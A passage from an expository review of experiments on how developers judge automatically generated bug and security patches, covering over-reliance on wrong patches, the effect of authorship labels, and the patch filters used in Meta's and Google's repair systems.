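That fall is only weakly significant, with a p-value of 0.081, or 0.060 in a second analysis that included the developers' fixes. If wrong suggestions had no effect on the number of correct patches, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in about six to eight of every 100 such experiments. Researchers usually want fewer than five. The experiment had only 40 attempts in each of these two conditions, and the bugs were hard for these students, so only 15 attempts succeeded even without a wrong suggestion. With numbers this small, the result could easily miss the threshold even if wrong suggestions do moderate harm.

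The loss of correct patches was only weakly significant. The rise in plausible but wrong patches, from six to 27, had a p-value below 0.0001, and in the regression the odds of such a patch increased about 17 times.

Eladawy and colleagues conclude that correct suggestions help much more than wrong ones hurt. This result depends partly on the low success rate without help, which left far more room for improvement than for decline. The comparison also measures only how often people produced a correct patch, so a plausible but wrong patch counts the same as giving up. Whether suggestions help overall in practice depends on how often the tool is wrong (a later section works through the arithmetic). In this experiment, nearly half of the tool suggestions were wrong. Across all attempts with a tool suggestion, 61% ended in a correct patch, compared with 37.5% without a suggestion. Plausible but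 wrong patches also became more common, rising from 15% to 32% of attempts.

### An earlier experiment with good and poor patches

A decade earlier, Tao, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more varied group in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014). Their 95 participants were 44 graduate students, 28 engineers from 11 companies and 23 workers from a crowdsourcing website. Each participant tried to fix as many as five real bugs, and together they submitted 337 patches. For each bug, they were given a good patch, a poor patch or only the name of the faulty method. The patches they submitted were correct 71% of the time when they were given a good patch, 48% when given only the method name and 33% when given a poor patch.

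The difference between 48% and 33% also fell just short of significance (p = 0.09) after adjusting for participant type, bug and experience. Two such results in the same direction, from different people and different bugs, make chance a less likely explanation than either does alone. However, the two experiments measured slightly different things, because Tao and colleagues classed patches as good or poor by how acceptable 85 developers and students had found them in an earlier survey, whereas Eladawy and colleagues classed them by whether they were correct.

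Tao and colleagues tried to prevent careless copying. They told participants that the supplied patches might not work and that the researchers had extra tests in reserve, and they required participants to justify what they submitted. Poor patches still seem to have misled some of them.

One poor patch, for a bug in the JavaScript engine Rhino, apparently did no harm. A loop that reset a series of records crashed if one of them was missing. The patch stopped the crash by deleting everything inside the loop, so the program no longer reset any records. People with this patch did as well as those who had only the method name, and the researchers suspect that the patch looked too simple to trust. A wrong patch may therefore do most damage when it resembles a normal repair. But people can't reliably identify a wrong patch by its crudeness, since the correct PHP patch in the MIT experiment also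 worked by disabling code.

The hardest of the five bugs shows that people have good reason to take suggestions seriously. Fixing it required adding a check several lines above the point where the program crashed. People with the good suggestion submitted correct patches 70% of the time, while nobody in the other two groups fixed the bug.

### Doubting a patch and submitting it anyway

Many of the students in the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues seem to have noticed that something was wrong. After each task they rated the suggestion from 0 to 10, and wrong suggestions averaged 6.05, compared with 8.75 for correct ones from a tool and 8.17 for the developers' fixes. One student wrote of a wrong patch, "I have this suspicion that the patch was not correct". Another thought the patch was treating the symptoms rather than the disease.

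These doubts often did not stop people from submitting a wrong patch. The average rating of 6.05 is above the middle of the scale, which suggests lukewarm approval more than rejection. The average may also combine ratings from people who recognized that the patch was wrong and people who were satisfied with it. Because the students gave their ratings after finishing, some may have become doubtful only when they looked back. We can't tell from the ratings how many of the 27 people who submitted a plausible but wrong patch doubted it at the time.

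Even students with firm doubts about the patch had no easy way to confirm them. The tests passed, so they would have needed to know what the program should do in a case the tests did not cover. The researchers had also asked for a fix, which may have made a doubtful patch seem better than none. The students did not know that about two in three suggestions in the experiment were correct, but at that rate, using a suggestion they could not judge would usually have been the right choice.

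After each task, the students wrote down what had caused the bug, which helps to show where their judgment failed. Some could only repeat the symptom, such as the type of crash. When the suggestion was correct, 30.3% failed to show that they understood the bug, compared with 75% when it was wrong. This difference is unsurprising, because a correct fix reveals much of the cause, while a wrong one can draw attention to the wrong part of the problem. Eladawy and colleagues give no comparable figure for people without a suggestion, so it is unclear whether wrong patches misled people about the cause or merely did not help them understand it.

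People who did not understand the bug submitted the suggested patch about equally often whether it was correct (20 of 27 cases) or wrong (23 of 30). Those 23 cases appear to account for most of the 27 plausible but wrong patches. In the other seven cases with a wrong suggestion, six people wrote a different patch and one submitted nothing.

The time people spent makes carelessness a less convincing explanation. Tasks took an average of 24.9 minutes with no suggestion, 23.5 minutes with a wrong one, 19.6 minutes with a correct one from a tool and 16.6 minutes with the developers' fix. Only the two kinds of correct suggestion saved a significant amount of time compared with no suggestion. On average, people with a wrong suggestion did not just paste it in and move on. Some may have looked for a better fix and gone back to the suggestion as their 30 minutes ran out, although average times cannot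 confirm this.

Students with more programming experience were not significantly better at rating wrong suggestions below correct ones, and experience did not significantly change how suggestions affected their success. Eladawy and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that novices can benefit from repair tools too. But with a sample of 40 students, the study had little chance of detecting a modest effect. The students also lacked familiarity with the project itself, which seems to be the most useful kind of experience here.

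The data from Tao and colleagues, which include professional engineers, show a similar tendency. Each extra year of Java experience increased the odds of a correct patch by about 13% but did not significantly change the effect of good or poor suggestions. People with above-average experience were correct 60% of the time when given only the method name and 45% when given a poor patch.

The students also remained willing to use repair tools after receiving a wrong suggestion. When Eladawy and colleagues asked how likely they were to use such a tool in their everyday work, the average answer was 9 out of 10. Only one of the 40 said the suggestions had confused him. The researchers had not told them which suggestions were wrong, so many of those who submitted a wrong patch may have thought they had fixed the bug.

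### Accepting or rejecting a revision in complex code

The students had to produce a fix, so rejecting a suggestion meant writing their own or giving up, but a code reviewer can reject a change without replacing it. On GitHub, for example, a reviewer might comment that a loop skips the last item, and someone can then attach a small revision that others accept or reject with one click.

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject one proposed revision. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code. A provenance label attributed each revision to either a human or an AI system. The researchers controlled for whether the revision was correct.

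The researchers distinguished over-compliance, which means accepting a wrong revision, from under-compliance, which means rejecting a correct one. They expected complex code to increase mental effort and uncertainty, making people rely more on quick judgments and on the suggestion.

Participants reviewing complex code accepted wrong revisions more often, a difference significant at the 5% level. The provenance label had no statistically significant effect on people's decisions. There was also no significant evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label, and Singh and colleagues treat the differences they observed there as exploratory.

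Complex code could increase over-compliance in two ways. It may make correct and wrong revisions harder to tell apart, in which case reviewers should also reject more correct ones. Or reviewers who cannot follow the code may accept the suggestion despite their doubts. The increase that Singh and colleagues report is in wrong acceptances, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but both could contribute.

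Either way, the finding fits what happened among the students who could not explain their bug. People are more likely to accept a wrong patch when they do not understand the code around it. This is a problem for automated repair because developers probably want the most help with complex code, and the result for the hardest bug in the experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that good patches are especially valuable there. If tools also make more mistakes in complex code, developers would see more wrong patches where they are least able to reject them.

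The lack of a label effect contrasts with what developers say about themselves. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in a pull request from an AI system than in one from a person, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it. If uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI system's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's.

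These answers may reflect what respondents intend to do more than what they actually do. The situations also differ because, unlike a small inline revision, a whole pull request from an AI agent raises questions about who will maintain the code. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI system's pull request, about twice the share who named it for a person's. Reviewers may therefore be stricter with AI-written pull requests for reasons that have little to do with spotting a wrong line of code.

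### Automation bias or a persuasive suggestion

It looks like an error of commission when someone submits a wrong patch because a tool suggested it, but neither experiment clearly shows that people relied on the tool instead of checking for themselves.

The students in the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues did not know whether a suggestion came from a person or a machine. They also never received a wrong patch written by a person, so the experiment does not show that a machine's mistakes are more persuasive than a person's. The times also do not show that students worked less when they had a wrong suggestion.

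In the cockpit experiment, the gauge readings did not match the wrong advice. Here the wrong fix passed every test, so a student who ran them all and believed the results could still submit it. Most of these students could not have fixed the bug in the time available anyway, since only 15 of 40 attempts without a suggestion succeeded.

The fall from 15 correct patches to eight looks most like over-reliance, because it suggests that a few people dropped or never began work that would have led to a correct fix. Even this may not be specific to automation. People often stay close to the first answer they see, whoever gives it, so a wrong patch from a senior colleague could have the same effect. The fall also has the weakest statistical support of any part of the result.

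Singh and colleagues come closer to testing automation bias because they varied what people believed about the source. The AI label should have increased over-compliance if people trusted AI systems more than they trusted other people, and reduced it if they distrusted AI systems. The label had no reliable effect in either direction, so the extra mistakes in complex code seem to come mainly from the difficulty of the code and from having a ready-made answer. Some participants may have trusted the AI label more and others less, which would leave little difference on average.

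Labels may also matter less where developers use AI every day. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that telling 447 Microsoft engineers that an author had used AI did not measurably change their ratings of the code. The next section covers some other experiments that did find label effects.

People can come to trust a tool that has been right for months, and a label on a single revision cannot reproduce that trust. Singh and colleagues' participants judged one revision, and Eladawy and colleagues' students each saw three suggestions without learning which were correct. Automation bias could therefore be stronger in daily work than in either experiment.

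If people accept wrong patches mainly because the patches are persuasive, language models could make the problem worse. A model can present a wrong patch in tidy code with a confident explanation of the bug, whereas TBar offered only an edit. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of a related risk, in which 60 freelance developers will repair security flaws with and without a model's help. Hidden tests will catch fixes that only appear to work. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, eight doctoral students submitted two such fixes without the model's help and none with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

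## Choosing between security patches before and after learning who made them

In two experiments, people chose a patch for a security flaw and then learned something about who or what had made it. The code stayed the same, so anyone who changed their mind did so because of the new information or a second look. One of the experiments also shows what people do when they must choose among patches that are all wrong.

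### Thirty-four patches for seven flaws

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. A patch has to remove it without breaking the program for legitimate users. For *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) ran repair tools on 79 known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. The tools found patches that passed the tests for only 14 of them. The researchers took seven of these vulnerabilities, with four or five patches each, 34 in total.

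They classed seven of the patches as correct and ten as partially correct, meaning that the patch fixed the vulnerability but might break something else. They classed the other 17 as wrong because those patches drastically changed what the program did. Six of the seven tools were general-purpose. The seventh, SeqTrans, specialised in vulnerabilities and drew on patterns from earlier repairs, but only one of its seven patches was correct.

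Seventy-two master's students in computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took part. They first had an hour and a half of training in vulnerabilities, which 58% had no earlier experience of finding. In a three-hour session, they saw all the patches for each vulnerability in VS Code and knew that every patch had passed the tests. They marked each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and adopted one per vulnerability. At this stage, the researchers described all the tools that made the patches as generic.

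### A strong tendency to say "wrong"

Papotti and colleagues report that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and 24% of the correct ones as correct. The paper also lists how many students gave each verdict on each patch, and those counts lead to different figures. Adding them up gives 67% for wrong patches and 22% for correct ones. (The counts show 73 verdicts per patch, one more than the stated number of participants.)

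| True status of the patch | Called correct | Called partially correct | Called wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 patches) | 113 (22%) | 114 (22%) | 284 (56%) |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 49 (7%) | 134 (18%) | 547 (75%) |
| Wrong (17 patches) | 127 (10%) | 286 (23%) | 828 (67%) |

In both sets of figures, students recognised wrong patches more often than correct ones, but they called most of the patches wrong, including more than half of the correct ones. Of their 1,659 "wrong" verdicts, 828 (50%) were about patches that were wrong. Exactly half of the patches in the set were wrong, so the students would have done as well by assigning the same number of "wrong" verdicts at random. The researchers still take the higher recognition rate for wrong patches as a sign that code review can filter out bad patches.

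The students used the verdict "correct" much less often, and it was more informative. They gave it 289 times, and the patch was correct in 39% of those cases, compared with 21% of patches overall. They also told correct patches apart from partially correct ones better than the researchers had expected.

A reviewer who rejects two-thirds of all patches lets few bad ones through, but also rejects most of the good ones. In the terms used for single suggestions, these students leaned heavily towards under-compliance. That is reasonable when a tool is usually wrong, and here only one patch in five was correct, but it would discard many good patches from a tool that is usually right.

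Experienced developers also find such judgments hard. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professionals assessed 189 machine-made patches for ordinary bugs, with five people judging each one. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%.

One vulnerability, in the archive-handling library Apache Commons Compress, could trap the program in an endless loop. Some of the correct patches on the list only removed code, and two students disagreed about this kind of edit. One disliked the patches because they "just remove parts of the code", while the other wrote that a patch "correctly removes unnecessary loops that serve no purpose". Participants in the MIT experiment had the same difficulty with the PHP patch that disabled a check.

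### Choosing when every patch is wrong

For two of the seven vulnerabilities, all five patches were wrong. A third had four partially correct patches and one wrong one. Students could reject a patch only by adopting another, though the paper's abstract describes them as adopting or rejecting patches. The researchers write that each participant had to "eventually adopt the less worst patch", which matches the 73 adoptions recorded for every vulnerability.

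The table shows what the students adopted before they learned anything about the tools.

| Vulnerability | Patches offered (correct / partial / wrong) | Adopted a correct patch | Adopted a partially correct patch | Adopted a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection, JavaMelody | 1 / 3 / 0 | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Information leak, Cloud Foundry | 2 / 1 / 2 | 30 | 8 | 35 |
| Endless loop, Commons Compress | 3 / 0 / 2 | 43 | 0 | 30 |
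| Unsafe data loading, XStream | 1 / 2 / 2 | 31 | 17 | 25 |
| Endless loop, Commons Imaging | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 | 28 | 45 |
| File access outside a folder, Spring | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Endless loop, Jenkins | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Total | 7 / 10 / 17 | 149 | 81 | 281 |

The published total of 101 for partially correct patches is wrong. The paper's table lists 28 adoptions of these patches for Cloud Foundry, but the figures for the individual tools add up to eight.

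With the correction, 55% of the 511 adoptions were of wrong patches and 29% were of correct ones. These figures make the students' choices look worse than they were, because 219 of the adoptions were for the three vulnerabilities that had no correct patch. For the other four, the students adopted a correct patch 51% of the time, compared with 36% expected by chance.

All of that improvement came from JavaMelody and XStream. For Cloud Foundry, 41% adopted a correct patch, and choosing at random would have produced one 40% of the time. For Commons Compress, the figures were 59% and 60%.

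The verdicts also show that students often adopted patches they had not called correct. They had to make 511 adoptions but called a patch correct only 289 times, so at least 222 adoptions were of this kind. For the Spring vulnerability, the five patches received 39 "correct" verdicts in total, so at least 34 of the 73 students called none of them correct and still adopted one. For Jenkins, the number was at least 36.

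Those students had judged the lists correctly, but they appear in the adoption record as having accepted a wrong patch. A "none of these" button would have let them act on their judgment, but it would also have led to some mistakes. One student wrote "I don't want to choose either of them" about the Commons Compress vulnerability, for which three of the five patches were correct.

Four of the five patches for Commons Imaging, a library for reading image files, fixed the vulnerability but risked breaking something else. The fifth, from SeqTrans, was wrong, yet it received 45 of the 73 adoptions. Having to choose a patch does not explain this result, because participants could have chosen one that fixed the vulnerability.

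SeqTrans was popular throughout, with 185 adoptions where an even split would have given it about 106. Of these, 140 were of wrong patches, half of all the wrong adoptions in the experiment. The students did not yet know that SeqTrans was a security tool, so something in the code must have attracted them. Papotti and colleagues suspect that its edits followed patterns people associate with a security fix, which could make even a wrong patch look convincing. A student's comment on the JavaMelody vulnerability, which let an attacker plant a script in a web page, is consistent with this. The student noted that two of the patches only deleted unsafe code while the other two encoded it, which "looks like a good start". SeqTrans had the correct patch in that case.

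The order of the patches may also have affected which ones people adopted, though the evidence is weak. The number of adoptions at each position differed from what the researchers expected, and they suggest that people favoured patches near the top of the list. But the first patch in the list was adopted 104 times, fewer than the expected 132, and the first three positions together received 362 adoptions, only slightly more than the expected 357.

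### Learning that one tool specialised in security

After the students made all seven choices, the researchers told them that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their answers. They told one group the truth, that this tool was SeqTrans, but made the same claim about a general-purpose tool to the other group.

In both groups, more students adopted the named tool's patches after hearing the claim, and the overall increase was highly significant. Switching often did not lead to a correct patch. In the group that heard the truth, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times.

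A student could switch from a correct patch to a wrong one on Cloud Foundry, Commons Compress or XStream, where the two groups together made 104 correct choices. If about half of those were in the group that was told the truth, the 17 switches undid about a third of that group's correct choices there. Learning the truth could lead a student to a correct patch only on JavaMelody, the one vulnerability that SeqTrans had repaired.

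The claim about SeqTrans accurately described the tool's purpose but didn't say how often it succeeded. The students seem to have treated the tool's purpose as evidence of its success rate. Papotti and colleagues call this authority bias, the tendency to believe or obey someone who seems to have authority. They recommend telling developers how often a tool is wrong.

They also consider whether the students used the second look to improve their answers, and reject this because so many switches brought no improvement. That does not settle the matter, since people can think again and still be wrong. The false claim is better evidence because it drew people towards a general-purpose tool whose patches they had already seen and passed over, even though the patches had not changed.

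It is less clear how much of the switching the claim caused. No group was asked to reconsider without new information, so the experiment did not measure how many students would have switched anyway. Telling students about a tool and then asking whether they want to reconsider may also suggest that the information ought to matter. The experiment also does not establish whether a false claim works as well as a true one. The group that heard the false claim made a larger share of its possible switches, but the statistical test could not show that the two groups behaved alike.

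### Two adequate patches from language models

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, by Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, uses a similar two-step design with newer tools and a different kind of label. The analysis covers 93 people: 79 master's students from Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and 14 professionals from three companies. Each person compared two patches for each of four Java vulnerabilities, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants were not told this, only that both patches had passed the tests.

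The researchers had checked that each patch fixed the vulnerability without changing what the program should do. When a patch failed this check, they asked the models again, and after five failed attempts they moved on to another vulnerability. Both patches were therefore adequate, so choosing either one was not a mistake in the way that adopting a wrong SeqTrans patch was. The results show what people prefer when both patches are adequate, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

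One of the four vulnerabilities, an endless loop in Commons Imaging, also appeared in the earlier experiment. None of the five patches from the older tools repaired it correctly, but both language models produced an adequate patch. A developer using current models may therefore have to choose between two good patches more often than the Amsterdam students did.

The participants saw the patches side by side as screenshots. They couldn't run the tests, browse the rest of the project or edit a patch. They had to pick one of the two, even if they thought the patches were equally good or that neither was acceptable.

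Before choosing, participants rated six aspects of each patch on a five-point scale. Iannone and colleagues then used logistic regression to test which rating differences were associated with the choice. The odds ratios below show how much the odds of choosing a patch rose with each one-point increase in its rating relative to the other patch, holding the other five differences constant.

| Rating | Odds ratio |
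|---|---|
| It preserves what the program already does | 2.64 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.51 |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.05 |
| It needs no further changes | 1.85 |
| I understand how it changes the program's behaviour | 1.53 (not significant) |
| I understand what it is meant to do | 1.16 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 2.64 raises a 50% chance of choosing the higher-rated patch to about 72%. People's understanding of how the repair worked was linked to their choice at least as strongly as their belief that it worked. The two are hard to separate, because people who like a patch may give it high marks for everything. The 14 professionals made only 56 choices, too few for any of the six ratings to reach statistical significance.

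People also explained each choice in their own words. Of the 372 explanations, 45% mentioned security, 36% how easy the code was to understand, 31% how well it handled errors and unusual input, and 20% how easy it would be to maintain. A few people described a conflict between these aims. One found the second patch easier to read but chose the first because it checked file names properly.

Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, and good coding practices in 14%, compared with 3%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because the patches had passed the tests. That assumption did no harm in this experiment, but it would be an error of omission if a patch looked plausible and was wrong.

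When participants were asked at the end what had influenced them, 86% gave a high score to readability, 82% to the comments in the code, and only 43% to the number of changed lines. Readability and comments are sensible tie-breakers between two adequate patches, but a wrong patch can also be readable and well commented.

### Learning that a person wrote the other patch

After participants chose a patch, they read in the questionnaire that a human had written one of the two patches and a language model the other, which was always false. For two of the four vulnerabilities, the questionnaire labeled each participant's chosen patch as the human's, and for the other two as the model's. Participants could then switch to the other patch. The table shows how many did.

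| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Language model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The odds of switching were three times as high when people thought a model had written the patch they had chosen (odds ratio 3.01, adjusted p = 0.004). For students alone, the odds ratio was 3.47 (p = 0.002). The test treats all 372 choices as independent although each person made four, so the evidence is probably a little weaker than the p-values suggest.

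The 12 people who switched away from a patch they believed a human had written provide the baseline that the Amsterdam experiment lacks. Roughly 6% of choices change on a second look even when the label favours the original choice. Labelling the patch as a model's work added 20 switches in 186, or about 11 percentage points. People still kept 83% of the patches they believed a model had written.

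The professionals switched only twice under each label. At the students' rate, they would have changed about five of the 28 choices with a model label. A sample this small could easily miss such a difference, so the experiment cannot show that experience protects people from the bias. Experiments by Ryan and colleagues, which Iannone and colleagues cite, suggest the opposite, because novices were more willing to adopt automatically generated fixes and experts preferred fixes written by people.

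In 271 of the 372 explanations of their final decision, participants didn't mention the supposed author, and mostly repeated or added to their earlier reasons. In 36, they said the author made no difference, and none of those people switched. In another 21, they openly expressed more trust in humans. One student who switched wrote, "I am biased to let the human expert patch through", and explained that it was unclear what the model had been asked to do.

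People who mentioned the author switched in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for those who did not. However, the explanations for 25 of the 44 switches did not mention the author. Some of these people had probably just reconsidered the patches, while others may have responded to the label without noticing or admitting it. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants admitted a bias against computer-generated code and defended it by calling the code too complex and hard to understand, although people had written that code.

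A similar bias appears outside programming. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between literary passages by a human and an AI system picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The effect persisted when the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" replaced the original ones, which named a famous author. Language models making the same choice favored the human label more strongly than people did.

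### Why labels attract, repel or do nothing

The security label made people more likely to choose a patch, and the language-model label made them less likely to. Both results make sense if people use a label as a clue to expertise. In Amsterdam, every patch came from a tool, so a specialist tool sounded better than a general one. In the later experiment, the alternative was a human developer, and the most common opinion about humans in the explanations was that they know more about the system or the subject. A label's effect may depend on the alternatives. No group had to choose between a specialist AI tool and an ordinary programmer, so the results don't show whether specialisation or being human would matter more.

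Butler and colleagues found no effect of an AI label among Microsoft engineers, but the same engineers did respond to a label showing the author's seniority. Each piece of code was attributed to either a junior (Level 1) or a senior (Principal) engineer. Reviewers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to the senior engineer. The effect was small but reliable, and it did not depend on the reviewer's own rank. The seniority label did not change how many comments reviewers left. Labels can evidently influence these engineers, so the lack of an AI effect needs a more specific explanation than indifference to labels.

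One difference was the meaning of the labels. At Microsoft, the code was labeled as the work of a human author who had or had not used AI, so a person remained responsible for it. The students in the patch experiment believed that a model had written the whole patch. Butler and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their result with a brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, in which engineers more often rejected patches supposedly written by an autonomous machine.

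Familiarity with AI tools may also matter. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent. It is unclear whether familiarity explains the students' behaviour. Many of them probably used such tools too, since they took part between May 2025 and January 2026, but the questionnaire had no question about this.

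The format of the decision probably also explains part of the difference. The Microsoft engineers rated one piece of code at a time, as did the participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where an AI label had no reliable effect on whether people accepted a revision. In both patch experiments, people could switch with a single click to a rival patch with a more appealing label. Many had little reason to keep their first choice, either because the two patches were about equally good or because they had been forced to adopt one that they had not called correct. In those cases, even a slight preference for one kind of author could change their decision.

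Also, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message describing the change. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and seven of 236 without it, so at least some of them read the label. In the patch experiments, the information about who made the patches appeared on its own immediately before people chose again, so it was much harder to miss.

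Labels can also change how carefully people check code, which a count of switches does not measure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tracked the eye movements and editor activity of 28 developers as they checked and fixed code from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Half of them knew from the start that a language model had written the code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), these developers searched and verified more than the others but had a higher mental workload. Participants in the two patch experiments learned the source only after they had judged the code, so the label could more easily influence whether they switched patches than how carefully they checked them.

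## What Meta's and Google's repair systems withhold from the developer

Researchers chose which patches people saw in the experiments so far, but at a company the repair tool filters them automatically. It may discard several patches before a developer opens one, or it may skip the bug. Meta and Google have published enough figures to estimate how many good patches their developers never see.

### Getafix and SapFix

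Getafix was in use by 2019 at Facebook, as Meta was then called. It suggested fixes for warnings from Infer, a program that looks for likely bugs without running the code. Most of these warnings concerned null dereferences, where code tries to use a variable that may be empty. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Getafix*, explain that the tool learned patterns from fixes that Facebook's engineers had already made. Several patterns could usually fit the same warning, so Getafix ranked them by multiplying three scores:

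- how common the pattern was among past fixes
- how often engineers had applied it at that distance from the line with the warning
- how few other places in the code it would fit

In one of their examples, a pattern that made up 2% of past fixes ranked above one that made up 5%, because it fitted one place in 200 while the other fitted one in 40.

Getafix took two to nine seconds on average to make a prediction, depending on the type of warning. It then ran Infer again on only the top candidate and showed it if the warning was gone, which happened 84% of the time. Otherwise the developer saw no suggestion, even if the second candidate would have worked. Bader and colleagues didn't show more candidates because each would have needed another Infer run and a longer list might have distracted people.

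In the first three months, developers dealt with about 250 null warnings that came with a suggestion, and they accepted it in 42% of cases. In another 10%, they wrote a fix that Getafix knew but had ranked lower. In 10%, they added an assertion, which tells Infer that the variable can't be empty, and in a further 10% they deleted the code. The team had deliberately removed these last two kinds of fix from the tool because they produced too many candidates to rank well and because the team didn't want to encourage people to silence warnings. So in roughly three cases out of ten, the developer used a kind of fix that Getafix could have offered but didn't.

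In a test on 1,268 past fixes, the top candidate was identical to the engineer's own fix in 381 cases, and one of the top five was identical in 526. Showing only the top candidate would therefore have hidden an identical fix in 145 cases. For warnings about the order of operations in a formula, the top candidate matched the engineer's fix in six of 49 cases, and one of the top five matched it in 30.

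SapFix, a related Facebook tool, repaired crashes that an automated testing system had found. Facebook's *Getafix* announcement credits Getafix with about half of the candidate fixes that passed SapFix's tests. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, SapFix sent its chosen fix to an engineer, who decided whether to deploy it. During early testing, reviewers accepted some of SapFix's patches, and Facebook put them into production.

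### From a failing test to a patch at Meta

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which handles a wider range of bugs. When a test starts to fail in the company's main code, a rule-based bot searches recent changes for the one that caused the failure and assigns the problem to an engineer. The agent, which uses Meta's Llama models, starts work in the background. It can search the code, read files and run tests. To change code, it describes the edit to a second model, which writes it. The agent then receives the test results and any warnings, and tries again if necessary.

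On 123 past failures, one run of the agent made the broken tests pass 42.3% of the time. With five runs, at least one succeeded 58.5% of the time. Meta still chose a single run for production, to limit cost and delay, so for many bugs there is no second patch to show the developer, although another run might have produced a better one.

A patch that makes the broken test pass then goes to a judge, a small language model that has been shown ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. The judge is meant to catch patches that pass the test in a way engineers would dislike, such as by using an outdated library. Meta discards the patches the judge rejects. It runs its wider set of automated tests on the rest, then sends them to a human reviewer with the test results and a log of the agent's steps.

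To test the judge, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches as acceptable or unacceptable. The table compares their labels with the judge's decisions.

| Engineers' label | Judge let it through | Judge discarded it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Unacceptable | 115 | 72 | 187 |
| Total | 161 | 83 | 244 |

Two measures describe a filter like this. Precision is the share of discarded patches that deserved it, here 72 of 83, or 87%. Recall is the share of bad patches that the filter discarded, here 72 of 187, or 39%. (The paper's own table attaches these figures to the acceptable patches, but the counts in its text show that they belong to the unacceptable ones.)

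The judge's precision partly reflects how many of the patches were bad. Engineers had rejected 77% of them, so a filter that discarded patches at random would have been right 77% of the time. The judge did better than random, discarding bad patches at twice the rate of good ones. But it raised the share of acceptable patches among those engineers would see only from 23% to 29%, and it hid about one good patch in five.

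Some of the "unacceptable" patches may also have been useful. Maddila and colleagues read 100 of the engineers' comments on the agent's work in production, and 19 were about partly correct patches that had helped. Some showed where the fault was, and others gave the engineer something to build on. The wrong patches for the Lang14 bug helped students in a similar way. A judge that answers only yes or no can't show which of the patches it rejects would still help a developer.

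It can also be hard to tell whether a patch is bad by looking at it. One engineer thought the agent was "being dumb" when it disabled a check in a test, then realised that this was exactly right, because the change that broke the test had disabled the function call the check tested for.

Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them (81%) and merged 405, which is 31.5% of those reviewed and 25.5% of the total. These figures cover only published patches, so they don't measure how many good ones the judge discarded. The review and merge rates also depend on more than patch quality. Nearly half of the 100 comments concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently, and some patches went unreviewed because nobody knew the code well enough.

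### Google's two filters

Google tested a stricter approach, with one filter before the repair attempt and another after it. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) calls the first filter bug abstention. A language model reads a bug's title and description, but not the code, and predicts whether the repair agent will succeed. Its instructions list five signs of likely success, including a clear description of the problem, a precise location and a fix that is likely to be small. If the model gives "success" a probability below one half, the agent doesn't attempt the bug.

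The second filter, patch validation, begins with ordinary tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original version of the files the patch changed, and writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. Next, the model compares the patch with this specification and gives a yes or a no. For a "yes", the system calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Google can show every patch with a "yes", or only those with scores in the top quarter or the top tenth.

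The team tried this on 174 bugs that Google employees had reported, making 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test hidden from the agent. The last two columns of the table are calculated by multiplying the published figures, assuming that a developer sees one randomly chosen surviving patch for each bug.

| Filtering | Bugs left | Success rate | Good results | Failures |
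|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention, then any "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention, then top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention, then top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

With the strictest setting, a developer would look at about two patches for each good one, instead of nine. But 162 of the 174 bugs would have no patch, and the developer would get six good patches instead of 20.

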